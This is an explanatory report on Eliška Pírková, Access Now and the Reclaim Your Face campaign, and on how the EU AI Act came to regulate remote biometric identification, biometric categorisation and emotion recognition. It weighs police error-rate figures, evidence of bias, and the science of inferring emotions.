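# Eliška Pírková and the campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance and emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

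## Eliška Pírková, Access Now and the Reclaim Your Face coalition

Eliška Pírková is a human rights lawyer who led the work on freedom of expression at Access Now, an international organisation that defends human rights online. In November 2020 Access Now and six other groups founded Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance, meaning the indiscriminate or arbitrary use of people's faces, voices or other bodily traits to watch them in public spaces. The campaign soon turned to the EU's AI Act, which was still being prepared, and called for outright bans on identifying people at a distance in public, sorting them into groups by their bodily traits, and reading their emotions. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. It bans some uses of each practice, with exceptions.

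Pírková is less closely connected with the campaign than her employer, Access Now, is. She worked on online speech there, and colleagues did most of the public arguing over biometrics, so separating her views from the organisation's takes some care.

### Basic terms

Biometric data is produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits, such as face, voice or gait. A photograph yields biometric data only when software measures the face in it and stores the measurements in a form that a computer can compare with others.

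Remote biometric identification (RBI) means recognising who people are at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a camera system used to find wanted people in a station hall measures every passing face and compares it with a whole database, and the people walking by may never learn of it. By contrast, a phone that unlocks by face makes a single comparison, with the face its owner chose to store. The Czech police ran an RBI system at Prague's Václav Havel Airport from 2018 to August 2025, according to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*. EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network of digital rights groups and another founder of the campaign.

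The Prague system identified people in real time as they passed the camera. Retrospective RBI, which the Act calls "post" RBI, runs on recorded footage, perhaps weeks after the event. Euronews (2023) observed that it draws less criticism than live RBI, although existing security cameras make it easy to use.

Biometric categorisation means using biometric data to sort people by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. A system can do this without identifying anyone by name. Emotion recognition means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, for example by scoring a job applicant's voice for nervousness. Article 3(39) of the Act includes intentions in its definition, which the law firm Bird & Bird analyses in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

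"Biometric mass surveillance" is a campaigners' term with a broad meaning. In February 2021, Access Now described it as the "blanket capture, monitoring or tracking" of people's identifying features, from facial expressions to how they walk. *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, published by the coalition, also includes "arbitrarily-targeted" use, which would cover watching a single group without good reason. Neither description settles whether the term applies when police have a judge's permission to look for one suspect and use a camera to scan a whole crowd, and campaigners and governments ended up disagreeing about that case.

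A full ban is a prohibition without exceptions. A law can also prohibit something in principle and then list permitted uses, and much of the dispute over the AI Act is about these exceptions. Article 5 of the Act sets out the uses of AI that it forbids, known as prohibited practices. High-risk systems are one category below. The Act allows them, subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

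### Pírková's work and what she has said

Early in her career, Pírková was a trainee at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises the EU's institutions on rights questions. According to *Eliška Pírková*, a biography published by the Unsound festival, she researched and co-drafted policy papers there on terrorist content online, AI's effect on fundamental rights and public authorities' use of facial recognition. She had also worked on minority rights at the Council of Europe and at a research centre in Kosovo, and was writing a doctoral dissertation on free expression and internet companies' liability for what their users post. The traineeship shows that she knew about facial recognition, but it is poor evidence of her opinions, since a trainee who co-drafts papers for an agency writes on its behalf.

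Pírková became senior policy analyst and global freedom of expression lead at Access Now, where she was responsible for content governance and platform accountability, according to Access Now's *Eliška Pírková*. She also sat on Council of Europe expert committees, one on hate speech and another on generative AI's implications for free expression. POINT's conference biography, *Eliška Pírková*, still listed her at Access Now in 2025, but Access Now has since marked her profile "Archived Bio", which suggests that she has left the post.

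Her longest piece of work on AI came through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose media freedom office ran a project on AI and freedom of expression in partnership with Access Now. She was one of the project's experts by May 2020, when the office released a video about speech during the pandemic, *Eliška Pírková explains the growing impact of AI on free speech* (2020). In 2021 the partners held four expert workshops, on security threats, hate speech, media pluralism and surveillance-based advertising. Pírková drafted each workshop's report with its chair and rapporteurs. She is also listed first of thirteen authors on the resulting policy manual, Pirkova, Kettemann and colleagues (2021), *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression*.

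Most of the manual deals with how platforms remove and rank content and handle advertising. Facial recognition comes up in a short chapter on governments that "piggyback" on the data companies collect. The chapter argues that companies build detailed profiles to sell things, and that public authorities then buy or demand the data. Its example is the US immigration service, which bought records of car number plates to find people it meant to deport. It also argues that people who think the state may be watching start to censor themselves, especially journalists and activists, and that surveillance harms minorities most. The chapter therefore sets out principles for states. One is that police should collect data only on concrete suspicion and obtain only specific records. The same principle states: "No bulk monitoring should be performed, including facial recognition that can enable mass surveillance."

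That sentence is the nearest thing to a statement by Pírková on biometric surveillance, but it is easy to read too much into it. She and twelve others put their names to a text that opposes bulk facial recognition but does not call for a full ban on RBI. Its test is suspicion and specificity, which would seem to allow a narrow search, and it concerns data that states get from companies rather than from cameras in public squares. The text also gives general advice to OSCE states and does not comment on the AI Act.

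There is even less evidence linking Pírková to the issue of emotion recognition. She introduced the agenda at the workshop on advertising, and the unsigned papers for it, in OSCE's *Expert workshop on surveillance business model* (2021), describe emotion recognition as a technique that advertisers were starting to adopt. The papers place it under a right not to be penalised for one's thoughts. In human rights law, a state may restrict what people express for good enough reasons, but the freedom to hold an opinion is absolute. If inferring what someone feels from their face intrudes on that inner freedom, no safeguard can make it acceptable and it must be banned entirely. Nobody at the OSCE workshop is on record as drawing that conclusion about cameras, and the papers do not show that Pírková held it.

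Pírková and colleagues urge states to ban harmful advertising that relies on pervasive tracking of people's ethnicity, gender, religious belief or sexual orientation. Reclaim Your Face makes a similar objection to categorising people by such traits, but the data used for this advertising is mostly about what people do online.

No statement by Pírková on the AI Act's biometric rules was found for this report. She may have made one, especially in 2020 or 2021, when the campaign was new. But the publications on her profile from July 2022 to May 2025 are about other subjects: the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), political advertising, media freedom, terrorist content and elections.

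When the coalition began collecting signatures in February 2021, Access Now's statement quoted two of Pírková's colleagues, Europe policy director Fanny Hidvégi and policy analyst Daniel Leufer. Leufer said that facial recognition and similar technologies "do not just pose a risk to our rights, they fundamentally undermine them". His wording is pointed because the AI Act grades risks and requires companies to reduce them, and someone who thinks the practice itself is harmful will not expect much from that method. In June 2021 Access Now and more than 175 organisations, activists and researchers called for a worldwide ban in a release that Scoop published as *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. A year later Access Now commented under its own name on draft EU guidelines for police use of facial recognition (Access Now (2022)). After travelling through Greece in May 2024, another colleague, Caterina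 Rodelli, wrote about surveillance at the EU's borders in *Surveilling Europe's edges*.

### The coalition and its citizens' initiative

Reclaim Your Face grew out of local campaigns. Its founders were Access Now, EDRi, the Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece, Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands, Iuridicum Remedium in Czechia and the SHARE Foundation in Serbia. Five more groups had joined by the launch, including Privacy International and Germany's Chaos Computer Club. In its launch statement, the coalition said such groups had already stopped facial recognition in French schools and an unlawful deployment in the Italian city of Como, and that volunteers in Belgrade had mapped the city's live facial recognition cameras. The coalition objected that police forces and local authorities were installing these systems quickly and in secret.

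The coalition's main instrument was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition through which EU citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law. Organisers must first register their request with the Commission, which accepted this one in January 2021 as a call to end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that can lead to mass surveillance. Organisers then need a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven member states. If they succeed, the Commission must meet them and formally explain why it will or will not act, but it does not have to propose a law. Biometric Update's *EU citizens initiative calls for ban on biometric mass surveillance systems* put the deadline for the Commission's response at six months.

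The initiative collected 78,092 signatures, less than eight per cent of its target, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*. Collection opened on 17 February 2021 and was originally planned to last a year, but it closed on 1 August 2022. Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany.

The coalition explained the shortfall in its farewell to the initiative, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* Only six of some ninety initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, it wrote, and all six had used targeted advertising on social media, which a privacy campaign could hardly do. The pandemic also kept volunteers off the streets. These are fair points, but they don't explain a gap this large. The signature count is also a poor guide to what Europeans think. The coalition cited a Fundamental Rights Agency survey in which 83% opposed sharing their face data with authorities.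 However, people may be unwilling to share their own data without wanting a ban on police use, and the petition did not show mass support for a ban.

The coalition grew during the initiative, from 22 member groups when the Commission registered the request to 76 organisations by the end, including football supporters, a trade union federation and advocates for Roma and Sinti rights. After complaints from members, the Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells a face search engine, €20 million in 2022. The Italian authority had already rejected a live facial recognition system bought by the police in April 2021. Portugal's government withdrew a bill on video surveillance and facial recognition, and Serbia's withdrew one that would have legalised biometric cameras. The Clearview fines and the Italian police decision rested on existing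 data protection law, before the AI Act was in force. Regulators could therefore already stop some of these systems case by case, but the coalition wanted a general rule.

### The making of the AI Act

Work on the AI Act began before the campaign. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, and political leaders promised "a broad European debate" on biometric identification in public, according to a Politico report reproduced in Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. The coalition said that a ban was still among the options the Commission was considering in November 2020.

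The Commission's draft of the Act, proposed in April 2021, prohibited some real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, along with certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that the draft did not ban biometric categorisation or emotion recognition. Reclaim Your Face took credit for the partial ban while calling it "not enough". The claim is plausible, because the coalition had lobbied members of the European Parliament, who then asked the Commission for a ban. *Prohibited AI Practices* also credits civil society groups, including EDRi and Access Now, with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. It is harder to say how much of the draft resulted from the campaign, because the detailed account of its influence comes from the campaign itself.

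Support then came from inside the EU institutions. In June 2021 the EU's two main data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for a ban. Parliament called for one in October, in a non-binding report. In May 2022 the two members steering the Act through Parliament both backed a ban, and one of them, Dragoș Tudorache, promised amendments to widen the Commission's text on remote biometric identification.

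Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, with a ban on real-time RBI in public spaces that had no exception for the police. It gave up the full ban in talks with the member states. By November it was considering "narrow" exceptions, Euronews' *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023) reported, and the deal reached in December included them. The deal also prohibited some biometric categorisation and some emotion recognition, neither of which the Commission had proposed to ban.

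The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. The cameras at Prague airport stayed on for another six months.

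## Remote biometric identification in public spaces: the case for a full ban

Much of the evidence on live facial recognition comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police use it openly and publish figures on it. The AI Act does not bind British police, but this is the practice Reclaim Your Face wants the EU to ban. According to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police first tried the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and have used it operationally since 2020.

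### How a live system works

The police start with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. Software locates the face in each photograph and turns it into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. Officers then set up cameras, usually on a van. When somebody walks into view, the software makes a template of that person's face and compares it with every template on the watchlist. It then indicates any likely matches, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026).

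Each comparison produces a similarity score for the two templates. The operators choose a threshold in advance, and a score that reaches it sets off an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If no score reaches the threshold, the system deletes the passer-by's template.

In London the threshold is at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the faces belong to the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but it also makes the system miss more wanted people, because a bad angle or an old photograph lowers their scores. A low false-alert rate can therefore come from good software or from a strict threshold. Police figures on street deployments don't separate the two, because nobody knows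 how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

The system has to scan everyone, because it cannot rule out a passer-by until it has measured their face and compared it with the watchlist. Engineers usually call this one-to-many matching. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) uses "many-to-many" instead, because even in a search for one person "every single person gets scanned". Checking a crowd of 100,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 takes a billion comparisons. Each comparison can produce a false match, so longer watchlists bring more false alerts unless the operators raise the match threshold.

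### The coalition's argument

Access Now published the core of the argument in June 2020, five months before Reclaim Your Face began, in its *Submission to the Consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). The submission lists Fanny Hidvégi and Daniel Leufer as contacts, not Pírková. Access Now observed that machine learning had made it much cheaper to process video, and therefore to watch a whole population. It held that states should never do this, "no matter how efficient, cost effective or accurate it may become". It also proposed banning a technology when reducing the risk is not enough and no remedy or safeguard could fix the problem.

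In May 2022, 53 organisations put a similar case to the European Parliament in an open letter, which AlgorithmWatch, a German group that signed it, presented in AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*. Taken together with EDRi's guide, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scanning a public space treats everyone in it as a suspect.
2. It ends anonymity in public, and this deters people from protesting, speaking freely and meeting others.
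3. The burden falls hardest on minorities.
4. No safeguard removes these harms while the scanning goes on.
5. The law should therefore ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, without exceptions.

The ban would cover shops and local councils as well as police, and recorded footage as well as live video.

Access Now's position in 2020 was a little softer. It wanted to end "untargeted" mass processing but would have let states permit proportionate "targeted identification checks". EDRi's guide argues that a camera in a public place can never single out one person without measuring everybody else. If so, no use of it is targeted, and the 2020 rule already excludes it. The argument therefore depends largely on whether briefly measuring a stranger's face is itself a serious wrong.

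The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, made the call in a joint opinion on the draft AI Act (*EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*, 2021). The features they listed ranged from faces and gait to DNA and keystrokes (Fortune, 2021). The heads of the two bodies said that remote identification in public spaces "means the end of anonymity in those places" (Computer Weekly). The Commission had proposed a prohibition with a list of police exceptions. The two bodies considered this contrary to the principle of proportionality, which requires that an intrusion be no greater than its purpose justifies (Bird & Bird, *Data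 protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition*).

This support matters because these bodies apply existing data protection law and know where it falls short. But their opinion was advisory, and their job is to protect personal data, not to find missing people or answer for suspects who get away.

### Errors

None of the five steps depends on the cameras making mistakes. Campaigners also complain about mistakes, and a hypothetical example shows why that complaint should be kept separate.

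Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and 10 of them are wanted. The system detects 90% of wanted people and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else. It will find 9 of the 10 and also flag about 100 of the other 99,990. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are correct, even though the system correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent people, because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by ten thousand to one. If the false-alert rate falls to 0.01%, there are about 10 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts are correct.

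Police now report rates far below both of these. The London figures come from the Metropolitan Police's annual report, which the BBC covered in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a separate trial by the British Transport Police on London's railways. The newest figures come from a five-month trial in Western Australia that ended on 31 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) gives these figures, relaying a report in the Guardian.

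| Police force | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | 962 | BBC |
| British Transport Police, trial reported Sept 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | none directly | Liang |
| Western Australia Police, five months to Oct 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 122 | Bot Mutiny |

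At the Metropolitan Police's rate, the hypothetical station would have one false alert every three days. That rate is hard to reconcile with EDRi's 2023 remark that these systems have "serious problems with accuracy", at least for forces that use good software and a strict threshold.

The figures need some care because police count their own errors and have an interest in a low number. The error rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police in Western Australia calculated theirs. The trial produced 292 alerts, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026), so 3% of alerts were wrong. That rate is still low, but it is nearly five thousand times the one police announced and more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert.

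Even a rare error can be unpleasant for the person misidentified. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after its facial recognition system mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. He declined to give his fingerprints and officers threatened to arrest him, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. By contrast, of the ten people falsely flagged in the year covered by the annual report, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

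Improvements in the systems have weakened the argument from error, which would be a problem for a campaign that relied on it, but they have not weakened the argument from anonymity. At every error rate in the example, the station's cameras measure the faces of 99,990 people whom nobody is looking for. Better accuracy may even make the loss of anonymity worse, because a more accurate system is more useful to a government that wants to know who attended a rally.

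### Whether scanning makes everyone a suspect

An obvious reply is that police already look at everyone. An officer at a station entrance with a photograph of a wanted man checks each face that goes by, and few people would say the officer treats them all as suspects. Airport staff search every bag. The Metropolitan Police also say that they put up signs where they use facial recognition, and that about 80% of Londoners support the technology. In a survey by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, 85% of respondents backed its use to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people who pose a risk to themselves.

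Comparing the camera to an officer with a photograph works well for a very small watchlist, but less well as the list grows, because no officer can remember thousands of faces. The two also differ legally. The camera creates a biometric template, while an officer's glance produces no biometric data, and EU law lets police process such data only if they meet strict criteria. The law generally prohibits shops, councils and other bodies from processing it, with specific exceptions that include consent. EDRi argues that consent means nothing in a public space, because anyone who needs to cross the square has to accept the scan. Even if a sign tells people about the camera, they can refuse only by going somewhere else.

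Civil Liberties Australia objected that police scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever". That is more accurate than calling someone a suspect when their face template exists for a moment and triggers no alert. Police normally need a reason connected to a particular person before they take that person's fingerprints, and live recognition removes this requirement for faces. How serious a wrong this is depends largely on what else the police can do with the system.

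### Anonymity and the deterrence of protest

If the police delete the template of everyone who is not on the list, an ordinary passer-by leaves no name or record behind and is arguably about as anonymous as before. The Metropolitan Police say they delete these templates immediately and permanently. In Western Australia, police say the system also pixelates the images of people not on the list in real time.

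The coalition reasonably answers that a passer-by is anonymous only because of what the police chose to put on the watchlist and what they chose to delete, and that the passer-by cannot check either. Watchlists already extend beyond fugitives. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, pointed out that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. Some of the people police look for are offenders living under court conditions. In Western Australia, alerts led officers to 146 registered sex offenders, more than the number of people they arrested. Most people will not mind that use, but it shows that who goes on a watchlist is a policy choice.

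Deletion cannaddress the risks of retrospective identification, which depends on keeping the footage. EDRi sees no important human rights difference between live and retrospective identification, and thinks the latter can be worse because it lets authorities reconstruct where someone went and whom they met over months or years. A journalist's source has more to fear from that than from a live facial recognition van outside a station. The coalition was right to object that the Commission's draft restricted only live systems.

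The claim about protest is harder to assess. The open letter reports that facial recognition, or in some cases only the fear of it, suppressed protesters and political opponents in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong. These examples show that governments can use the technology against dissent, but not how many people in a European democracy would stay at home because of a camera van, since protesters in Russia and Hong Kong also had to fear arrest and prison, with or without cameras. AlgorithmWatch's presentation of the letter doesn't measure the effect. EDRi describes "the constant feeling of – or even just fear of – being watched" but doesn't measure it either.

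Police statistics cannot show how many people the cameras deter from demonstrating, because a person who stays at home sets off no alert. Researchers could compare turnout at similar demonstrations with and without announced cameras, but turnout also depends on the weather and the cause. Surveys are easier, though people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Deterrence is plausible, though the size of the effect is unknown. It depends on what people believe about the cameras, so even a scrupulous deletion policy may not reduce it much.

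How much the missing evidence about protest matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Access Now argued in 2020 that it should fall on whoever wants to deploy a system, and that with facial recognition precaution should come before innovation. On that view, the missing evidence is a reason not to use the cameras. A government that gives more weight to the arrests will want evidence of harm before it gives the cameras up.

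### The burden on minorities

Eight of the ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. They also cite National Physical Laboratory tests that found the system balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses.

Ten cases can still be informative. If 40% of the people scanned were black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people only about 1% of the time. If half were black, it would happen about 5% of the time. By this simple test, the force's claim holds up only if around half of the people scanned were black, well above the black share of London's population. That would count in the software's favour, but it would also suggest that the police put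 their cameras where black Londoners are. EDRi objects to both the bias in the software and the places where authorities deploy it, and better software can fix only the bias.

Still, eight people in more than three million scans is a tiny number. The open letter's gravest example, China's persecution of Uyghur Muslims, differs because the government deliberately used facial recognition to single out a minority. That makes it weak evidence of what happens in London or Prague, though it is good evidence of what the technology makes possible.

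### Safeguards, missing children and terrorists

A full ban is hardest to defend when the person being sought is a kidnapped child or a terrorist on the way to an attack. The child's parents would take little comfort in knowing that the ban had protected other travellers' anonymity.

In ordinary use, the technology mostly finds people other than terrorists and missing children. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* lists protecting vulnerable people among its purposes, but when the force defended the system in 2026, it cited rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences, and did not mention terrorism or missing children. In Western Australia, 1.38 million scans helped officers locate 10 people for a welfare check. The arrests are a real benefit, and some are for very serious crimes. One woman arrested in Croydon, south London, had been wanted for more than 20 years after failing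 to appear in court over an assault.

It is much less clear how much crime the cameras prevent. The Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026 and made 173 arrests as over 470,000 people passed, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force credits the pilot with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier, a figure reported in IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a fall in crime across London.

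Defenders of exceptions usually propose two safeguards, a short watchlist limited to people sought for serious crimes and a judge's approval for each search. Neither reduces the number of people scanned at a given place and time, so the coalition is right, strictly speaking, that no safeguard removes the harm. But both can make it much smaller. If a judge allows a search for one abducted child, at one station, for three hours, the cameras still measure everyone who passes, but the police delete the templates and nobody has reason to avoid a demonstration the following week. Many people would accept such a search, and an argument about anonymity alone does not show that they are wrong.

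EDRi answers that any exception is like "drilling a hole in a bucket, no matter how small the hole". This makes most sense as a point about equipment. To start a search within an hour of a kidnapping, the police need cameras, software and trained staff already in place. They can then widen the search just by adding people to the watchlist. On this reading, a full ban mainly serves to prevent later uses of the equipment beyond the one first allowed.

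London's experience gives some support to this worry. The police began with a trial at a carnival, expanded to more than three million scans a year, and then installed fixed cameras in Croydon. They plan to install more in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. But Parliament has never passed a law specifically on live facial recognition, so London is weak evidence of how far use would spread under a narrow statute with judicial oversight.

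Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy on live facial recognition and lost in April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The two judges found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, and rejected the argument that it gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to target, Local Government Lawyer reported. However, the claimants had asked only whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with those rights, so the court did not decide whether police should use the technology at all. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

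Some British campaigners now argue about the terms on which police may use facial recognition. In June 2026, digital rights groups sent the government a list of the "minimum, necessary" protections they wanted in a law on the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). The government announced its plan on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It intends to legislate for specific powers and duties and to create an independent oversight body that can enforce standards. The framework is also meant to help police adopt "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies".

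## Biometric categorisation and emotion recognition: the case for a ban and what the Act prohibits

Biometric categorisation and emotion recognition work without identifying anyone, unlike the facial recognition police use to find out who somebody is. An advertising screen can estimate that the person in front of it is a woman of about thirty who looks bored, and switch the advert, without comparing her face with anyone else's. The argument from anonymity is therefore weak against these two practices, because they can lead to bad treatment of people who remain anonymous. Access Now (2021) made a different case in its August 2021 response to the Commission's draft of the AI Act.

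### What the two terms cover

To build either kind of system, developers usually collect recordings of many faces or voices and label each one, for example as "female" or "angry". The software learns which measurements tend to go with which label, then scores new people against those patterns. Emotion labels are a weak point because "angry" usually describes how a face looked to the labeller, who could not know what the person felt.

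The final Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Recital 18, an explanatory note at the front of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), gives happiness, anger, shame and amusement as examples. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

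Biometric categorisation means "assigning natural persons to specific categories on the basis of their biometric data". The definition excludes functions that are "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons", such as an online shop's filter that measures customers' faces to show them how a product would look.

Access Now found two faults in the 2021 draft. The first concerned the term "biometric data", taken from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which limits it to data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Software can guess at emotions from heart rate or sweat, but these may not identify anyone, so a company could argue that the rules did not apply to its product. Access Now proposed replacing the term with "data relating to their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics"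 and covering groups as well as individuals.

Access Now also objected that the draft listed hair colour and "sexual or political orientation" side by side, as if software could infer both from a body in the same way. Its *Here’s how to fix the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* likened this to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. The organisation wanted the definition to cover only traits that software can reasonably infer from bodily data, and a separate ban on inferring anything else, including gender, race, political orientation and migration status. Without that ban, the narrower definition would have left a product that claimed to detect people's politics outside the rules on categorisation.

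Access Now largely won the first point. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) note that the final definition of biometric data no longer mentions unique identification, and they count heartbeats, gait and typing patterns as biometric. Some doubt remains, because under recital 14 the term should still be read in light of the GDPR. Access Now lost the second point. The list of categories moved to a recital, where it now includes religion and personality traits.

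### Whether outward signs reveal emotions

Most software that infers emotions from faces relies on some version of the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions. According to this theory, people everywhere share a small set of emotions, each with its own facial expression. If that is right, software can infer a person's emotion by measuring their expression.

The main scientific review, by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), found that this last step often fails. People do scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but in fewer than a third of cases. They also scowl when they are concentrating. The review describes three shortcomings:

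- **Limited reliability:** the same emotion does not consistently produce the same expression.
- **Lack of specificity:** the same expression can go with several emotions, or with none.
- **Limited generalisability:** findings from one culture or situation may not hold in another.

The reviewers wrote that technology companies were spending heavily on reading emotions from faces, but that "the science of emotion is ill-equipped to support any of these initiatives". EU legislators accepted this criticism, and recital 44 of the Act lists the same three shortcomings as reasons for concern.

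Later research gives Ekman some support. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. It found that particular expressions went with particular situations, such as awe with fireworks, and that about 70% of these associations held across twelve world regions. So expressions are not arbitrary, and they may vary less between cultures than the 2019 review suggested. But the study matched faces to situations and did not measure what anyone felt. Employers and police want to know about individuals, and a pattern across millions of videos is a poor guide to what one person feels.

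Access Now also quoted Ekman, who called most of the emotion recognition technology he was seeing "pseudoscience". His criticism is significant because the products use his theory. Access Now's other source, a biometrics trade association, said that nobody can infer emotion from "a mathematical template of the face". This is less useful evidence because it is true of the templates used to identify people, while emotion software usually measures facial movements. Access Now acknowledged that there had been no comparable review of voice-based systems, but thought that similar concerns applied.

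Errors do more harm if they fall mainly on one group. In December 2023, Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* warned that companies already sold "aggression detection" systems that labelled images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. This warning was most likely based on Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), which Access Now had cited in 2021. Rhue ran about 400 official portraits of American professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. On average, Face++ scored Black players as about twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as about three times as contemptuous. Face++ still rated Black players as angrier when Rhue compared players who smiled equally.

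The result is good evidence that those two products were biased at the time, but weaker evidence for the claim about aggression, because neither product was an aggression detector and every picture was a posed portrait of a male athlete. The software is also old, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face service. Anyone selling an aggression detector today should have to show that it does better, but Rhue's figures don't measure how biased it is.

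The scientific argument can only support a provisional ban. Access Now accepted this in 2021, when it wrote that exceptions could follow if someone proved that a system worked and did not undermine fundamental rights.

### Dignity and freedom of thought

The second argument is meant to hold even if the software works perfectly. It rests on freedom of thought, which, unlike freedom of expression, is an absolute right. Access Now cited the lawyer Susie Alegre, who argues that emotion recognition interferes with freedom of thought.

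Access Now argued that emotion recognition software has real effects even if it cannot detect emotions, and so cannot read anybody's mind. If police detain a protester because software scored her as aggressive, she loses her liberty whether or not she was angry. People will also feign emotions if they believe a system is judging their mood. Access Now gave the example of a Canon office in China where cameras let workers into certain rooms only if they smiled.

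This reply is convincing, but it changes the argument. The harm now comes from what police or employers do with a score and from the pressure to behave in ways that score well. Inference alone doesn't cause those harms, which depend on who uses the system and whether the person being scored can refuse. People often guess at each other's feelings, and few would call it a violation when a friend notices that someone is upset. A doctor may do the same with a patient who has asked for help.

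Unlike friends, machines can monitor people constantly, keep records, and apply one doubtful theory to a whole workforce. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a survey of workers in British telecoms and finance call centres, where 81.3% of respondents faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers could not see the criteria and feared losing points for their tone or accent. These are strong reasons not to use such systems on people who cannot opt out, but that rule is narrower than a full ban.

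### Inferring ethnicity, politics and sexual orientation

In arguing against biometric categorisation, Access Now mainly criticised the work of Michal Kosinski, a business school professor who had published papers on inferring sexual orientation and political views from photographs of faces. It called the work "flawed, dangerous research" and cited several scholars who had criticised it. It objected more fundamentally to the idea that a face determines what someone believes: "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face."

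The objection works better against the claim that bone structure determines people's opinions than against a statistical guess about those opinions. In the study on politics, software shown the faces of a liberal and a conservative correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have relied on glasses, beards or the angle of the head, all of which people choose. Using such a correlation doesn't deny that people can think for themselves, just as a pollster doesn't deny it by guessing someone's vote from their postcode.

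A better objection is that the guesses are dangerous whether they are right or wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men are gay, and software classifies 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men correctly. It will flag 40 gay men and 190 straight ones as gay. In a country that punishes homosexuality, this would put 40 men at risk of arrest for something they had kept private and 190 for something untrue. No legitimate use that would justify this risk comes to mind.

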